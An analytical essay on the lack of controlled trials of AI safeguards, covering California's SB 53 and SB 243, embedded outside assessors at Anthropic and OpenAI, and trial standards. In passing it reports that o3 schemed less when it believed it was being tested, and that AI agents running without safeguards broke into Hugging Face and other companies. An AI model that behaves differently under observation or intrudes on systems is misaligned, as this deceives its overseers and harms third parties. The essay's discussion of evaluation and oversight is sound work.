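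For alignment training, developers usually compare a new model with its predecessor. When Anthropic calls a model safer than the one before, it means that "it scored better on a set of evals someone built", according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). The best exception is a 2025 test by OpenAI and Apollo Research of training meant to stop models from scheming. The rate of covert misbehaviour in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% after this training. The researchers also found that o3 misbehaved less when it thought it was being tested, so the improvement in real use may be smaller.

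This agreement with the record is weak evidence, because anyone who knows the record can choose explanations that fit it. The forecasts for 2027 are a fairer test, especially the one for break reminders shown to adults, which a company could trial cheaply and with little risk. If the main obstacles are cost, ethics and the rarity of harms, companies will probably publish a trial of break reminders before a trial of anything more serious. If fear of embarrassment and lawsuits matters more, even that trial will stay private or never happen, while the same companies continue to test subscription offers.

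If a company does run a live trial, it will probably be one whose protections people already doubt, because such a company has the most credibility to gain. The trial will probably compare two versions of a protection, so that no result can show that the company's work was worthless.

### What the law asks developers to prove

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is the leading American law on the most powerful AI models. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the text quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". It must also describe how the developer applies its protections, reviews them before release and uses outsiders to assess whether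 they work.

A developer could meet all of these requirements by describing its red-teaming. SB 53 doesn't require anything like the "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that American drug law does. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also leaves the choice of comparison to the developer. Signatories promise to define levels of risk that "are measurable" and to check how well their protections withstand attempts to defeat them. Neither SB 53 nor the code requires a developer to report how well the same attacks work without the protections.

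*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, explains the thinking behind this. AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule might lock in ineffective practices. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own protections and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. This approach could still lead to controlled tests if the officials checking these claims ask for them. Officials could request matching results with each major safeguard on and off without telling a company which safeguards to use.

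SB 53 also lets developers write the rules they must follow. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but the company may change the framework if it publishes a justification within 30 days. All twelve policies in *Common Elements* provide for later updates, while only nine specify when the company would stop a release. An outside review in July 2026 found that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols, according to Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

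A company that tests a rule and finds it useless should drop it. But a company might also drop an effective rule because it is expensive, and without a published test, outsiders can't tell which happened. California could ask that a company's justification for weakening a rule include any test of that rule.

Another California law, SB 243 (as passed in 2025), requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but the reports won't show whether those referrals helped anyone. An operator can't lawfully run a trial that gives some of these minors no break reminder, but it could still randomly vary the wording or show some of them the reminder after one hour rather than three.

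Courts may have more power than legislators to bring about these trials. When a state settles a lawsuit over harm to teenagers, the company usually agrees to add new protections. The state could also require the company to introduce them region by region, in random order, and publish the results. This would resemble the federal rule that let a state change its welfare program only if it ran a trial. Because the company has already agreed to add the protections, the trial would be little extra burden.

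### Whether outside assessors may run experiments

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outsiders "employee-like access". These *embedded assessors* could run the tests that developers avoid, if their agreements allow it.

Anthropic began with METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to its own risk teams'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings. Anthropic can require them to remove sensitive information in agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

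Anthropic has already used that power heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. A test of a safeguard should need fewer redactions, because the share of attacks that succeed with a filter on and off reveals little about how to build a better model. The attacks themselves may still have to stay secret.

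Assessors can also get a company to revise its claims. In May, METR (2026) published its review of part of an Anthropic risk report, together with an updated review that took into account changes METR expected to the report.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and involved four outside organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* add details of those two organisations' agreements.

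| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Tests it may run | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine oversight | Its own tests on selected models and saved stages of training | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Analysis with its own software | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |
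| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Experiments that try to draw out misbehaviour | The first phase covers one training run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception and similar problems | Some of its own tests | Six weeks, and no publishing about models used only inside OpenAI |

All four can therefore do more than observe. But none of the announced plans mentions training a model with and without a particular safety method, or withholding a protection from users. OpenAI's first assessments concern training and use inside the company, so they don't cover crisis replies or protections for minors, where the public evidence is weakest.

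The publishing rules could also interfere with a controlled test. Developers don't normally release a model with its safeguards removed. If OpenAI treats such a model as internal-only, Transluce could publish the results for the protected version but not for the unprotected control. An earlier arrangement had the same problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside groups tested models for cybersecurity and biological risks both with and without safety mitigations. The groups wanted to know what the models could do, but comparing the two sets of results would also have shown what the mitigations prevented. Sample contract terms treated the outputs of unreleased versions as confidential and required OpenAI's written approval before publication.

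Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx said those conversations matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

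The assessors did win some useful rights. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce will report which requests for further access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its own conclusions. It will also give its complete findings, including any the public can't see, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company.

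Assessors could help without running experiments themselves, by counting how many safeguard tests a company starts and how many it publishes. Rivals would learn almost nothing from these counts, so the company would have little reason to redact them. If a developer had run nine tests of its crisis replies and published two, readers would know that seven were unpublished and could consider why. Embedded assessors could make unpublished AI tests visible, as public registers did for drug trials, without waiting for a law.

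### Standards that nobody has to follow

Guidance on how to run a good trial already exists. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines based on five principles. Researchers should measure what they claim to measure, make sure the intervention caused the difference, state whom the result applies to, use sound statistics, and publish enough for others to check. Some of the guidelines are specific to AI, such as keeping the same version of the model throughout the trial and watching for people in the control group who secretly use a chatbot.

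The guidelines concern uplift studies, but most of the advice also applies when researchers randomise a safeguard rather than access to the AI.

For a new claim about cause and effect, the guidelines allow a 0.5% chance of finding a difference when the intervention does nothing, instead of the customary 5%. A trial then needs about 70% more people. For example, detecting that a safeguard halves a harm that affects 1 in 100 users would take about 7,900 people in each group rather than 4,700. A large chatbot company could easily find that many, but the stricter standard could prevent a small academic team from running the trial.

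Nobody with power over developers has required them to follow these guidelines. Medical journals could insist on registration because researchers wanted to publish in them. AI developers publish system cards on their own websites, where no editor can reject them. The closest equivalent to an editor may be an outside assessor whose name gives a system card credibility. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If several respected assessors refused to endorse a claim that a safeguard works unless they had seen results from a control group, developers would have a reason to run controlled experiments.

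### Who could pay, and what they would want to know

Money for outside evaluation has grown quickly. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for it, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The work will include testing safeguards. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. One percent of Anthropic and Accenture's combined investment, $20 million, would pay for ten trials as expensive as Active Site's study of laboratory novices. Lack of money is therefore a weaker excuse for not running trials than it was, although people who can run a large one remain scarce.

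Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded assessors. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but an unpaid assessor still needs the company to invite it back.

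Large customers could demand tests without paying for them. A bank that wants to give AI agents access to its email could ask each supplier how often prompt injections succeed with the supplier's defences on and off. It could also run its own test by sending harmless fake attacks to its agents and randomly switching the defence on for half of them. Insurers could offer lower premiums to developers with good controlled evidence. But in 2025 several insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, and insurers that exclude those claims have no reason to investigate the risks behind them.

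Both groups would mostly demand proof of protections against problems that cost businesses money, such as data theft. Developers already test those protections fairly well. A teenager's family buys one subscription and has no bargaining power. School districts have more, because they buy for thousands of children at once. A district with 60 schools could introduce a chatbot's new protections to its schools in random order over a school year, and require the supplier's cooperation in the contract.

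### Where the comparison with drugs and welfare breaks down

AI developers can test many protections much faster and more cheaply than a drug company can test a pill. This makes controlled tests more likely, but it also makes selective reporting easier. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a crisis message, none of which works. If each has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help by luck, the chance that at least one appears to help is about 40%. A chatbot company could test all 20 at once and publish only the favorable result, while a drug company would need years to run 20 trials. A public count of the tests companies start may therefore be even more necessary for AI than it was for medicine.

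Models also change within months, so results about them go out of date faster than results about drugs. But frequent releases give a developer more chances to run a trial. A company that updates its chatbot four times a year has to give each update to some users first, and it could choose them at random.

In most countries, no regulator approves an AI model before it goes on sale. China is a partial exception, because many public chatbots there must pass a security assessment. A 2024 Chinese technical standard sets a pass mark of at least 95% refusals on a sample of questions that a chatbot ought to refuse. Meeting it doesn't show which protections are responsible, because the test involves no comparison. Elsewhere, developers earn money while the argument about evidence continues, as did the makers of drugs that were already on sale in 1962.

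Competition further discourages testing before release. If one developer holds back a model for six weeks to test a safeguard, its rivals may release theirs first. This is a good reason to apply any pre-release testing requirement to every developer at once, as drug law does. A holdout avoids the problem because it begins when the product launches and delays nothing.

Switching off a safeguard can also be more dangerous than giving someone a placebo, because an AI agent can harm people outside the test. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models were also running without their usual monitoring when they broke into three companies. So developers don't object on principle to running a model unprotected. But before researchers turn off a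 safeguard to measure its effect, they need to isolate the agent with other controls that stay on throughout the test.
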